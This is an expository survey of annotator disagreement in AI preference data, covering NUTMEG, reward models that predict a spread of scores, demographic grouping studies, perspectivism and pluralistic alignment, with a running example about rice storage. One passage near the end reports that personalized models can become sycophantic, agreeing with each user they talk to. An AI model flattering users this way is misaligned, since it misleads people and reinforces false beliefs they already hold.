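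Suppose three of the five rice annotators are professional cooks and the other two are not, and each has a competence of 0.8. If they pick at random when they spam, each matches their group's true label 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%, of the time. The cook who caught the four-hour figure and the cook who likes short answers both chose A, and the third cook clicked B by mistake. Both non-cooks chose B.

A model with one true label for everyone favors B by 9 to 1 and treats both labels for A as errors. NUTMEG favors A by 9 to 1 for the cooks and B by 81 to 1 for the others, so it treats only the misclick as an error. This is a clear improvement, but one of the two remaining labels for B came from the annotator who overlooked the figure, and NUTMEG treats that mistake as part of a group's perspective.

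Ivey and colleagues tested whether NUTMEG recovers true labels by generating artificial data with known true labels. They simulated 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, who labeled 500 items with five labels each. They varied the share of items on which the groups truly differed from none to all, and the average rate of spam from 0 to 25%. Majority vote, Dawid and Skene's method and three later related methods recovered the majority's labels well, but got more of the minority's labels wrong as the groups differed on more items. NUTMEG recovered most of the labels for both groups.

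The model's estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, against 0.58 for MACE, a widely used model that assumes each item has a single true label. A project using a model like MACE can therefore mistake good annotators with a different view for poor ones.

Spam reduced accuracy less than scarce data did. Raising the spam rate from 0 to 25% cut accuracy on the minority's labels by about 4% on average. When a group makes up a fifth of the annotators and each item gets five labels, about a third of the items have no label from that group. For those items, NUTMEG can estimate the group's view from similar items that the group labeled. Ivey and colleagues varied group size while keeping spam at 10% and having the groups differ on 20% of items. The table shows how often the model recovered the smaller group's true label.

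| Labels per item | Group is 10% of annotators | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 74% | 83% | 91% |
| 5 | 72% | 85% | 92% | 98% |
| 9 | 82% | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| 15 | 89% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Since the groups agreed on 80% of the items, a project that assumed the smaller group always shared the majority's view would be right about 80% of the time. With five labels per item, NUTMEG does worse than that for a group that makes up a tenth of the annotators. Ivey and colleagues advise projects to make sure each group labels enough items, instead of just collecting more labels overall.

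The model also overestimates how often groups disagree when they nearly always agree and underestimates it when they nearly always differ, and spam makes both errors worse. A project whose groups hold almost the same views could therefore mistake scattered annotator errors for a difference in perspective.

Results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues used ratings of how polite emails are and how offensive Reddit comments are, and split the annotators in turn by age, education, gender and race. They ran NUTMEG on the ratings and trained a language model to predict each group's cleaned labels. They then compared its predictions with the raw labels of people who had not contributed to the training data. For politeness, the predictions were significantly better than those of models trained on raw labels, majority votes or MACE's labels, except when the annotators were split by race. For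 offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly.

Ivey and colleagues attribute the second result to disagreement that had little to do with the groups. Some comments were ambiguous, such as "What a gem!", which could be sincere or sarcastic. Ratings of others depended on whether a person minds swearing in a compliment. Preference labels may be more like the offensiveness data, since a taste for short answers probably doesn't follow age or gender closely, but Ivey and colleagues didn't test the model on preference labels.

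### Reward models that predict a spread

A reward model can also represent disagreement without sorting annotators into groups. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that give each response a mean score, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely people's scores for it vary. The gap between the scores of A and B then follows a bell curve with

mean = μ_A − μ_B

standard deviation = √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

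The correlation ρ accounts for people's tendency to judge similar responses alike. During training, Zhang and colleagues estimate it from the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. They then divide the curve into ranges, one for each label. A gap of less than 0.5 in either direction is a tie, a gap from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant one. Training adjusts the means and spreads until the predicted share of each label is close to the share of annotators who chose it.

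Suppose that in two pairs of responses, A's mean is 0.5 higher than B's and ρ is zero. If σ is 0.25 for both responses in the first pair, the model predicts that nearly everyone will call the pair a tie or slightly prefer A. If σ is 1 for both responses in the second pair, it predicts that 24% of people will significantly prefer A and 8% will significantly prefer B. An ordinary reward model would give the two pairs the same gap.

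Zhang and colleagues built a second kind of model for HelpSteer2, where annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. It predicts the share of annotators who would give each score. A response counts as divisive if the predicted shares of 1s and 5s are both high.

They used AUROC to test whether the models could find diverging preferences. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen diverging item as more divisive than a randomly chosen item on which annotators agreed, so guessing scores 0.5. For ordinary reward models, they took a small gap between the two scores as the sign of divergence. They trained each model from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and tested it on 500 items per dataset.

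| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, trained on majority votes | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, trained on every label | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Earlier mean-and-spread model by Siththaranjan and colleagues | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-spread model by Zhang and colleagues | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Model that predicts the share of each score | Not applicable | 0.648 |

The ordinary models did no better than guessing, even when trained on every annotator's label. Two larger reward models from other teams scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref. Predicting the spread did not reduce accuracy. The new mean-and-spread model correctly predicted individual annotators' choices 66.4% of the time on MultiPref and 68.4% on HelpSteer2, almost exactly as often as the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes. The earlier mean-and-spread model was right only 53.3% and 57.4% of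 the time. Its training ignores ties and doesn't distinguish slight preferences from significant ones, which suggests that ties and strength of preference are worth recording.

An AUROC of about 0.6 is still too low to judge a single item reliably, since the model would get about four in ten such comparisons wrong, but it may be enough to choose items for people to inspect. Zhang and colleagues used the model that predicts scores to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests, by predicted divisiveness, and read the top 50. In 21, some models had complied and others had refused, and in eight the prompt was underspecified. We would need the same counts for ordinary WildBench prompts to know how much the ranking helped.

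The "hidden context" that Siththaranjan and colleagues describe includes annotators' mistakes as well as their preferences, so a wide spread can come from either. If half the annotators miss a false statement and mark the response "much better" while the other half catch it and mark it "much worse", the model will learn a large σ for that response. It would learn the same σ if every annotator had read the response perfectly and they had split the same way over its length. A developer who trains a chatbot to treat every wide spread as legitimate disagreement would sometimes be training it to accommodate annotators' mistakes.

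### When the groups don't match the differences

NUTMEG can distinguish a group's shared view from an annotator's error, but only if someone has already sorted the annotators into the right groups. It assumes that everyone in a group has the same true label for an item. If the annotator who likes short answers were in the non-cook group, that group's labels would be two for B and one for A. The model would then treat a sincere preference for brevity as spam, as a single-truth model does. If that preference affected the annotator's labels on many items, their competence score would also fall.

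Demographic groups are the easiest to name, but they are often poor predictors of how an individual labels. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this on about 112,000 judgments of whether online comments are toxic, made by 5,002 American annotators. Their baseline model had a separate component for each annotator. They then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, education level or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people among the groups at random. The results for gender are typical. Scores run from 0 to 100 and weight toxic and non-toxic labels equally.

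| Annotators | Individual components only | With gender groups | With random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Nonbinary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |

The differences were not statistically significant for any of the four attributes. The title refers to the mistake of inferring an individual's traits from their group's average. For example, white annotators may be more likely on average to call African-American English toxic, but a particular white annotator may not be. But the baseline had already learned from an average of up to 17 labels per person, so knowing a person's gender or age probably added little information. Orlikowski and colleagues also considered only one attribute at a time, and they suggest that groups might matter more when the comments concern those groups directly.

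*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) addressed the first of these problems by also testing on people whose ratings were not used in training. The researchers combined five datasets, with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators of how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text is. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating from the text alone, the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education, or the text plus an ID number for the person.

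For new texts labeled by annotators the model had seen in training, demographic details improved predictions a little and the annotator's identification number improved them much more. Using both brought no clear further gain. For new annotators, neither did noticeably better than the text alone. The demographic details had mainly helped with annotators who had a unique combination of attributes. Those details identified a single person, so the model was learning that person's habits. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun et al., 2025) reports that putting the attributes in a prompt without further training doesn't consistently improve a model's predictions of a group's judgments and sometimes makes them worse.

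The politeness ratings in *Beyond Demographics* come from the same collection as those on which NUTMEG helped. Both results can be right, because Ivey and colleagues predicted the overall split of labels within a group, while Orlikowski and colleagues predicted individual annotators' ratings. Accounting for a small average difference between age bands can improve predictions of a group's split but barely affect predictions of one person's rating. Some of NUTMEG's gain may also have come from modeling several groups at once, regardless of who was in them. Shuffling annotators among the groups at random, as in the 2023 study, would show how much of the gain depends on the real groups.

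A project could instead give each annotator their own component or identification number, which avoids naming any groups. This works for existing annotators, but the model can't predict what a new user wants, and it learns each person's regular mistakes along with their tastes. Ivey and colleagues suggest forming groups from people's labeling behavior, though they haven't tested this with their model. In preference data, this might well identify people who like short answers, but it might also group people who miss the same false statements because they stop reading before the end of long responses. NUTMEG would infer a separate true label for that second group and rate its members as highly competent because they agree with each other.

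## The perspectivist case against a single correct label

A model that gives each group or annotator its own true label does not assume that an item has one correct label for everyone. Perspectivism is the view that annotation projects should drop this assumption too, and should keep and model differing labels instead of reducing them to a gold label. Perspectivists often combine three claims: some items have no single correct label, projects should keep and publish every label, and models should predict individual people's answers or the spread of answers. A developer can accept any one of these claims and reject the others, and the evidence for some is much better.

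### From seven myths to weak and strong perspectivism

Computational linguists have known for more than twenty years that a single correct interpretation is a convenient idealization (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). In 2015, Aroyo and Welty turned this doubt into a general criticism of how projects collect labels, organized around seven beliefs they called myths. Most of their examples come from sentences in which annotators marked how two terms are related.

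| Myth | Aroyo and Welty's reply |
|---|---|
| Each item has one correct interpretation | "Cause" and "side effect" are both reasonable labels for the gadolinium sentence |
| Disagreement is bad | Annotators disagree about unclear sentences and agree about clear ones, so disagreement is information |
| Detailed guidelines help | One set of guidelines places Monica Lewinsky in Washington in a sentence about her coming "here" to get away from it |
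| One annotator per item is enough | The spread of labels settled only at about 15 annotators per sentence |
| Experts are better | Medical experts marked a causal link that they knew to be true but that the sentence didn't state |
| All items count equally | A vague sentence should count for less than a clear one |
| Labels stay valid forever | Annotators might have called Osama bin Laden a hero in the 1990s and a terrorist after 2001 |

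Aroyo and Welty's alternative, crowd truth, has many annotators judge each item and records how many chose each label. These counts show the range of reasonable readings and how clear the item is. Aroyo and Welty present this approach as a new theory of truth, on which truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and depends mostly on agreement. Their evidence is hard to reconcile with the theory. They fault the medical experts for reading a causal link into a sentence that doesn't state one. They also report accuracy scores of 81% for the crowd and 79% for the experts, which can't be calculated without right answers to compare with.

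Plank made a narrower case in 2022, accepting a gold label for questions such as whether an image contains a bird. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that two views can't both hold, and says that researchers have largely overlooked the problem of telling errors from real variation.

Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, divided the position into two versions:

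- **Weak perspectivism:** the project collects labels from as many annotators as it can, takes them all into account, and then combines them into one label per item.
- **Strong perspectivism:** the project collects several labels per item and keeps all of them when it trains or tests models.

Weak perspectivism is less radical than its name suggests, because a project can still settle on one label after hearing from several people. A majority vote among the five rice annotators would qualify, and so would a meeting at which experts air their views and then agree on a summary. Strong perspectivism doesn't require new methods either. The simplest method Cabitza and colleagues describe is to repeat each item in the training data once for every label it received, as a developer does when training a reward model on all five rice labels.

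They recommend at least 12 annotators when there are two options, so that a majority can be statistically significant. Even a unanimous panel of five isn't enough, since five people choosing at random would all agree about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold.

A longer version of the paper by Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) suggests how to choose between the two approaches. It places tasks on a spectrum from objective to subjective, and warns that keeping several labels can undermine reliability in some tasks, though it can preserve individual judgement in others. Neither version solves the problem of separating subjectivity from error. The 2023 paper lists this as a research question, and adds that researchers still have to work out when the separation is possible at all.

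### Whether some items have no single correct label

If disagreement is only noise around one true answer, collecting more labels should reveal that answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this by taking 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and asking 50 annotators per pair to mark on a slider how likely the second sentence was, given the first. After removing unreliable annotators and pairs with too few usable labels, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 labels each.

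They reasoned that noisy labels should form a single bell curve around the true answer, with a wider curve for a harder pair. For each pair, they set aside ten labels, fitted the rest with one bell curve and with a mixture that could contain several, and checked which fit predicted the ten better.

On about 20% of the pairs, the mixture contained a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight. Where the mixture and the single curve differed, the mixture usually predicted unseen labels better, so the second cluster was not specific to the people who had answered. For one such pair, the answer depended on whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully. More labels would only have measured the two clusters more precisely. But most pairs fit a single curve, so the study also supports looking for one answer most of the time.

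A second cluster shows that a sizeable group reads the sentences differently, but the group could be wrong, because a shared false belief would also produce a stable cluster. The study also doesn't cover tasks with a written standard, because Pavlick and Kwiatkowski gave light instructions and asked for people's best judgement, as in descriptive annotation.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether missing context explained the disagreement. Annotators judged new pairs as single words, as full sentences, or with the first sentence inside its original paragraph. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. The rewrites by Liu, Wu and colleagues raised agreement sharply, but they fixed one reading, whereas a paragraph gives annotators more to interpret. Longer texts are also more tiring, as Pavlick and Kwiatkowski acknowledge.

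On other tasks, agreement can be low even when there is a correct answer. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes an inference task on which annotators disagreed because they had trouble imagining a different scenario, even though typically only one label was correct. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.25 for doctors grading slides of ovarian cancer, a task that presumably has a right grade.

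So some items lack a single correct label, but we can't identify them from a split among annotators. For preference items, a better argument starts from the question that projects ask.

### Keeping and publishing every label

Keeping every label is useful whether or not an item can have several correct answers. A project can compute a majority vote from five labels at any time, but it can't recover them from the vote. Researchers who believe in one true label need the individual labels as much as perspectivists do, since Dawid and Skene's method uses them to estimate how often each annotator errs. The method also requires knowing who gave each label, which some datasets, such as HelpSteer2, don't record.

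Plank asks researchers to publish individual labels, even if only for a small part of a dataset, along with details such as annotator IDs and the time each annotation took. But *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) found 103 datasets on argument quality, only 24 of which include individual labels.

The main drawback is cost, because several people have to judge each item. Publishing personal details also risks annotators' privacy, since a rare combination of age, race and education can identify an annotator. Plank asks only for what researchers can release responsibly.

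A project can keep a label without training on it. If the rice annotator who misclicked later corrects the label, the project can store both answers and the reason for the change. A developer who wants only considered preferences can use the correction, and a researcher who studies misclicks can use the original.

### Predicting individuals or distributions

An ordinary classifier outputs a probability for each label, but Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that these probabilities didn't match the share of people who chose each one. Even on pairs where BERT, a language model from 2018, had picked the annotators' most common answer, its probabilities were much further from the actual split than chance would explain.

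Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained models on individual annotators' labels instead. Their data included 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled for hate speech by about three of 18 annotators. Their best model shared most of its layers across annotators but had a separate final layer for each one. To produce a single answer, it predicted all 18 annotators' labels and took the majority.

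The models were scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds more of the hateful posts and wrongly flags fewer others. The new model scored 59.5 at predicting the annotators' majority vote, against 57.3 for a model trained on majority votes. Training a completely separate model for each annotator gave a score of only 53.5, probably because some annotators had labelled too few posts. On six emotion-detection tasks, the new model did better on two and worse on four, and the ranges of scores largely overlapped.

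Both comparisons treated the majority vote as the right answer, an assumption perspectivists reject. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues didn't score the ordinary model against individual annotators, so the study can't show how much better the new model represents them. The new model's clearest gain was in predicting disagreement. The spread among its 18 predicted labels tracked the real disagreement between annotators better than standard measures of a model's confidence. A moderation team could use that spread to send contested posts to a person.

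### The 2025 shared task

Leonardelli and colleagues organized a competition, the third in a series called Learning With Disagreements, in which 15 teams predicted human labels on four datasets. The organizers scored systems in two ways. Soft-label scoring compares the predicted split of labels on an item with the actual split. If a system predicts 70–30 and annotators split 60–40, the two differences of 0.1 add up to 0.2. Perspectivist scoring gives the system an annotator's ID and compares its prediction with that person's label.

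| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Best error on individual labels | Error from always guessing the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony in nine languages, yes or no | 18,778 | 506 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Paraphrases, rated −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Inference (VariErr) | 500 | 4 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The largest gains came on the two datasets in which the same four people labelled everything. The leading systems there also used the annotators' written explanations, which most preference projects don't collect. On the irony dataset, which had 506 annotators, only one system was significantly better than always guessing the most common label. The best soft-label error was 0.422, where 0 is a perfect match, so the predicted share of annotators who would call a reply ironic was off by about 21 percentage points on average.

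Sorensen and Choi's Opt-ICL system came first overall on both kinds of scoring. It gave a language model as many of an annotator's earlier labels as would fit in the prompt and asked it to label the next item. Adding the annotator's demographic details made a negligible difference. The three best systems all predicted each annotator's labels, then added them up to get the split. This suggests that predicting individuals and predicting the split are compatible goals when a model has information about its annotators.

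The competition's target for the inference data was VariErr's raw first-round labels, including those that annotators later took back. A system that predicted only the labels annotators stood by would therefore score lower than one that also reproduced their mistakes.

The ranking of systems also depends on the measure. Sarumi et al. (2025) used the same four datasets to test five models that draw on information about annotators, and none consistently performed best.

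### People the model hasn't met

Every annotator in the competition's test data had also appeared in the training data, but most of a chatbot's users have never labelled anything. Lo, Casola and colleagues (2025) therefore built *PERSEVAL*, a testing framework that trains models on one set of people, the annotators, and tests them on another, the users. The model may be given a user's traits, such as age or nationality, or only an ID. An ID carries no information about a new person's views, so in that case the model also gets a few of that user's labels, either during training or afterwards. The standard version also removes the test texts from the training data, so that a model can't reuse other people's labels for the same text.

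Models predict some annotators less accurately than others, even among annotators they were trained on. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets. The algorithms made larger errors on annotators who tended to disagree with others, but not significantly larger errors on those who had supplied fewer labels.

This result is discouraging for perspectivists, who hope to represent minority views. It may mean that the algorithms fail to learn unpopular opinions, but it could also mean that the annotators who often disagree include many careless ones, whose random clicks are impossible to predict.

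*Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (Yung, Ignatev and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence for both. Its 164 annotators read pairs of sentences with no linking word between them and chose a phrase that fitted, such as "because" or "whereas". About ten people labelled each item. The study compared a model that learns each annotator's habits with one that learns the split of labels and ignores who gave them.

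| | 5 categories | 17 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator model: accuracy on individual labels | 84% | 44% |
| Distribution model: accuracy on individual labels | 46% | 29% |
| Better at predicting the split of labels | Each won on two of four measures | Distribution model on all four |

With 17 categories, the annotator model correctly predicted 25% of the labels from annotators who often disagreed with the majority, compared with about 45% for everyone else. It learned some annotators' habits well, including one's consistent preference for the "contrast" label, but it failed with two who often chose "no relation". The researchers read those items and found that the two used the label when a relation was hard to work out, so it reflected difficulty rather than a view about the relation.

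Yung and colleagues then sorted 300 labels by hand, three on each of 100 items. Of these, 35% matched at least one of the other two labels on the same item. Almost half of the rest differed because the text was ambiguous, and about one in six were annotation errors, meaning that the researchers could find no justification for them. As with offensive tweets, a careless label that looks reasonable would pass this check. Both models were also built on RoBERTa, a 2019 model, so a current one might do better with 17 categories.

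For preference data, these results favor annotator models when people have steady tastes and distribution models when they don't. Each person's inconsistency limits both kinds of model. If each annotator has a favorite in every pair and picks it 80% of the time, as the repeated judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would suggest, a perfect annotator model would still mispredict one label in five.

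### "Better" for whom and for what

The question "Which response is better?" does not specify who is judging or what the response is for. For the two rice answers, it could mean which one this annotator would rather receive, which one most home cooks would choose, or which one is safer for someone with a pot of rice on the counter. Each of these questions has a correct answer, and the answers may differ. The original question has no single correct label because it is incomplete, and adding more annotators would not settle which meaning is intended.

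This argument doesn't depend on how often annotators disagree, so it applies even to items on which all five happen to agree. It also allows for error, since annotators can still answer a question about their own preferences wrongly.

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) carried the idea over from labels to the behavior of language models. They describe three ways in which a model can serve people who disagree:

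- An Overton-pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers in one response.
- A steerably pluralistic model adopts a particular perspective when asked.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as people in a given population would.

Lowmanstone and colleagues class perspectivist models as steerable because they predict what a specified person would say. CINEMETRIC, a framework described by the Lamarr Institute (2025), applies the same thinking to chatbot evaluation. It has language models judge conversations while playing evaluators with different personas, which it matches to real people. Its usefulness depends on whether those personas answer as the people would, and earlier attempts to simulate people by listing their attributes in a prompt have had mixed results.

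### What remains of a correct answer about the rice

Even if the rice item has no single correct label, perspectivism still allows for errors in it. The four-hour limit is wrong however many annotators accept it, and the misclicked label does not reflect the judgment of the annotator who gave it. The recorded split can also be wrong, because it counts the misclick and the oversight as votes for B.

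What has no correct answer for everyone is whether brevity or detail matters more, and a project has no reason to overrule either taste.

A chatbot doesn't have to choose between the two. It could open with the one-day limit, put the correct storage advice underneath, and let readers stop where they like. This is roughly what an Overton-pluralistic model would do. A steerable model could give two sentences to a user who asks for a quick answer. Matching the distribution of labels is more dangerous here, because it would copy the annotators' mistakes as well as their tastes. A model that matched the five recorded labels would give B to three users in five, and they would read that rice can stand on the counter for four hours.

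## Objections to perspectivism in preference data

Most critics of perspectivism accept that some disagreement is legitimate, but they object to treating every label as legitimate and to leaving open what a chatbot should do when its annotators disagree.

### Slips counted as perspectives

If a project keeps all five labels on the rice item and trains a model to imitate each annotator, it treats the misclick as part of one annotator's perspective. Kraus and Kroll criticize the view that all annotators' responses to a subjective task are equally valid, because labelled data always contain some noise. Ghafouri and colleagues present evidence that people score things they have no opinion about. This makes the problem worse, because two guesses can look like two points of view.

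Perspectivists largely concede that their approach makes annotation quality harder to check. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), a position paper sympathetic to the approach, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues warn that perspectivism will see limited use until projects can check quality without discarding disagreement. They recommend checks that don't compare annotators with each other, such as repeated items, several qualification rounds, and control items on which no reasonable person could disagree. In preference data, a control item might pair a sensible answer with gibberish.

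These checks assess annotators rather than single labels, so they would miss a careful person's misclick on the rice item. Perspectivist researchers can also lose evidence of slips when they clean their data. When Lowmanstone and colleagues merged duplicate texts in their 46 datasets, they chose a label at random wherever the labels conflicted. Presumably one annotator had judged the same text twice and answered differently, and a project needs those repeated judgments to measure test-retest consistency. The objection is therefore a reason to leave some labels out of training, but not to delete them.

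### Stable views that rest on falsehood or prejudice

A stable, sincere label can still be an error, as it is for an annotator who believes the four-hour figure. Prejudice can also produce stable labels, since someone who dislikes immigrants may reliably choose the response that disparages them. That label may not be an error, but a developer could still have good reason not to train on it. "Legitimate" therefore also has a normative sense, which concerns whether a label should have any influence on how the model behaves.

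Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues object that perspectivists rarely state the bounds of acceptable disagreement. The bounds are easy to set for a painting of a bird, which annotators can reasonably label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". For hate speech, researchers often let the combined labels define the bounds, which are then hard to find and contest.

They also point out that "bias" can mean distance from the average label, as in statistics, or prejudice, as in ordinary speech. An annotator whose labels are far from the average may belong to the community that a comment attacks and understand the comment better than the others do, in which case the average reflects the prejudice. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites a similar argument, that a majority vote may be systematically wrong when the people a statement targets are a minority of the annotators. So a project can't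 identify prejudiced labels by how far they are from the average.

Somebody has to decide which views count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators might have. They may extend the judgement of the system's designers, who can't judge every item themselves. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community prefers. Or they may have the authority to decide, as a representative group. The table applies these roles to the two labels.

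| Annotator's role | Label based on a false belief | Label based on prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | Designers can overrule it | Designers can overrule it |
| Provide evidence about a fact | Poor evidence | Poor evidence if the prejudice distorts the judgement |
| Provide evidence about a community's preferences | Records what someone now chooses | Records what someone now chooses |
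| Decide with authority | Counts, though the group should have the facts first | Counts only if it is a reasonable view of the question |

Coyne argues that a lone annotator has no authority. A random or representative group can have authority, but the company probably also has to agree to be bound by the group's decisions, and companies rarely do so explicitly. Most preference projects therefore can't defend training on a prejudiced label by saying the public decided. They can say the label accurately records what some people prefer, but they still have to decide whether to train on it.

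Annotators often don't know whose standards they are supposed to apply. OpenAI's InstructGPT instructions asked them to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne notes that this could mean according to company policy, community standards or their own opinion. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain low agreement between annotators.

Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues propose choosing openly, for each task, between the extremes of giving everyone an equal say and relying on people with relevant expertise, which can include lived experience. For the rice item, a project could ask food-safety specialists about the four hours and anyone about the length.

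### One model, one answer

A chatbot gives one reply at a time, so keeping the labels separate only postpones the choice between them. Sometimes no choice is necessary. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues give the example of one annotator who prefers a response because it is non-discriminatory and another who prefers the alternative because it is concise. A concise, non-discriminatory response would satisfy both annotators.

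Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, looked for this kind of overlap by asking which responses were acceptable instead of which was best. Twenty Malaysian participants judged three responses to each of 107 prompts about contested matters in Malaysian life, with three participants per prompt. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to at least two participants. A system that keeps only one winning response per prompt would discard the other acceptable ones.

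The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted each one at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same result. The study shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but the figure doesn't show that the discarded answers express different cultural viewpoints. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of that. Chua and colleagues also give the example of Malaysia's independence. Some people date it to 1957, when Malaya became independent, and others to 1963, when Malaysia was formed, but a good answer can give both dates.

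When no response suits everyone, a developer has at least four options.

| Option | Who decides | What happens to the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging or majority vote | The larger group | Loses whenever the groups want different things |
| Stated policy | The developer, or a body it appoints | May lose, but can see the rule and argue against it |
| Personalization | The model, by predicting what each user wants | Gets its preferred answer if the prediction is right |
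| Asking the user | The user | Gets its preferred answer, but has to ask for it |

Averaging is fairest when people are in the minority on some questions and the majority on others. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to accept when people vote on many issues and have other chances to win. If the same 30% of annotators always want short answers, they will be outvoted on every item where the preference depends on length.

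Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, compared majority voting with keeping every rating. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts related to gender, then trained seven models on the ratings. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. But the full set had about three times as many ratings as responses, so part of the gain may come from the extra data. Lower toxicity also doesn't mean that the output suits the people who were outvoted.

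A stated policy keeps responsibility with the developer. Coyne thinks this suits questions of style, since a company has a claim to decide its own product's style. For political controversies, Coyne prefers binding input from the wider community, because otherwise a few designers decide for everyone. Coyne also recommends collecting and combining labels differently for each quality, such as accuracy or tone. That would separate the four-hour figure from the taste for detail, but someone would still have to decide how to weight the two. Coyne acknowledges this, and replies that any method producing a single score already contains such a weighting.

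Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues argue that personalization, which seems to avoid overriding minority views, changes the problem without necessarily solving it. It helps to adjust a scientific explanation to a student's level, but not to support misinformation that a user already believes. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) adds that a model can represent many views across the population and still agree with each person it talks to. Personalization may also work worst for the people it is supposed to help, since Lowmanstone and colleagues' algorithms predicted dissenting annotators less accurately than others.

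Asking users what they prefer avoids having to predict it, and works well for choosing between brevity and detail. It doesn't help with a question like how long rice keeps, because a user who asks that doesn't know the answer. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* argues that a model should also make disagreement visible when a user states one view and other views are reasonable. It proposes a score that separates models that revise an answer for a reason from models that give in without one.

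Personalization and asking the user both leave the decision to the user, which is reasonable when only the user bears the consequences. But someone who keeps rice on the counter for guests is also deciding for the guests. A developer can let the user choose the length of the answer while applying a fixed policy to the safety advice.

### Truth, sincerity and working conditions

In *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, Valette (2024) argues that perspectivists mistake sincerity for truth. Aroyo and Welty describe crowd truth as a new theory of truth, but in Valette's view a crowd's labels record opinions. A project that values sincere opinions would also need to know the annotators' state of mind, including whether they were tired, hungry or worried about the future.

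The criticism works against Aroyo and Welty's broadest claims, but less well against Plank's narrower case. It is also weaker for preferences, because a sincere reply to "Which answer would you rather receive?" is a true report about the annotator, apart from misclicks and overlooked facts. Valette's point about state of mind still matters, because someone may sincerely prefer a short answer at the end of a long shift and a detailed one the next morning.

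Valette also compares annotation to a production line. Managers design the task, while annotators see only samples of the data and do repetitive, solitary, badly paid work that can expose them to harmful material. The Perspectivist Manifesto condemns the loss of annotators' opinions but mentions pay only in a footnote. Valette argues that these working conditions affect the data as well as the annotators, because arduous work may cause some of the variation that perspectivists value, especially when the labels are fine-grained.

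Valette gives no measurements for this, though a project could test it by having annotators judge the same items with more time and better pay. Some related evidence suggests that annotators lack what they need to do the work well. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues cite a survey that asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, what would help with confusing tasks. More than half wanted more context, and over two thirds thought knowing the purpose of the labels would help.

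Valette would replace much of this work with material that already contains people's judgements, such as reviews with ratings, and with fewer tasks that require more skill and pay better. For chatbots, the nearest equivalent is feedback from users on answers to their own questions. Users don't have to guess what someone else wanted, but they can still misclick or overlook a false figure, and nobody has trained them to check.

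Valette is right that perspectivism doesn't improve annotators' working conditions, but majority voting relies on the same labor. The objection is a reason to check for fatigue and confusion before attributing a disagreement to differences in perspective, but not a reason to prefer a single label for each item.

### Treating a group as one perspective

Sorting annotators by gender, race or politics risks attributing the group's average view to each member. Ali and colleagues found that, on average, men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than white participants did. But people in the same group often disagreed about toxicity. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38 among men and among women, 0.35 among white participants, 0.44 among Black participants, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives.

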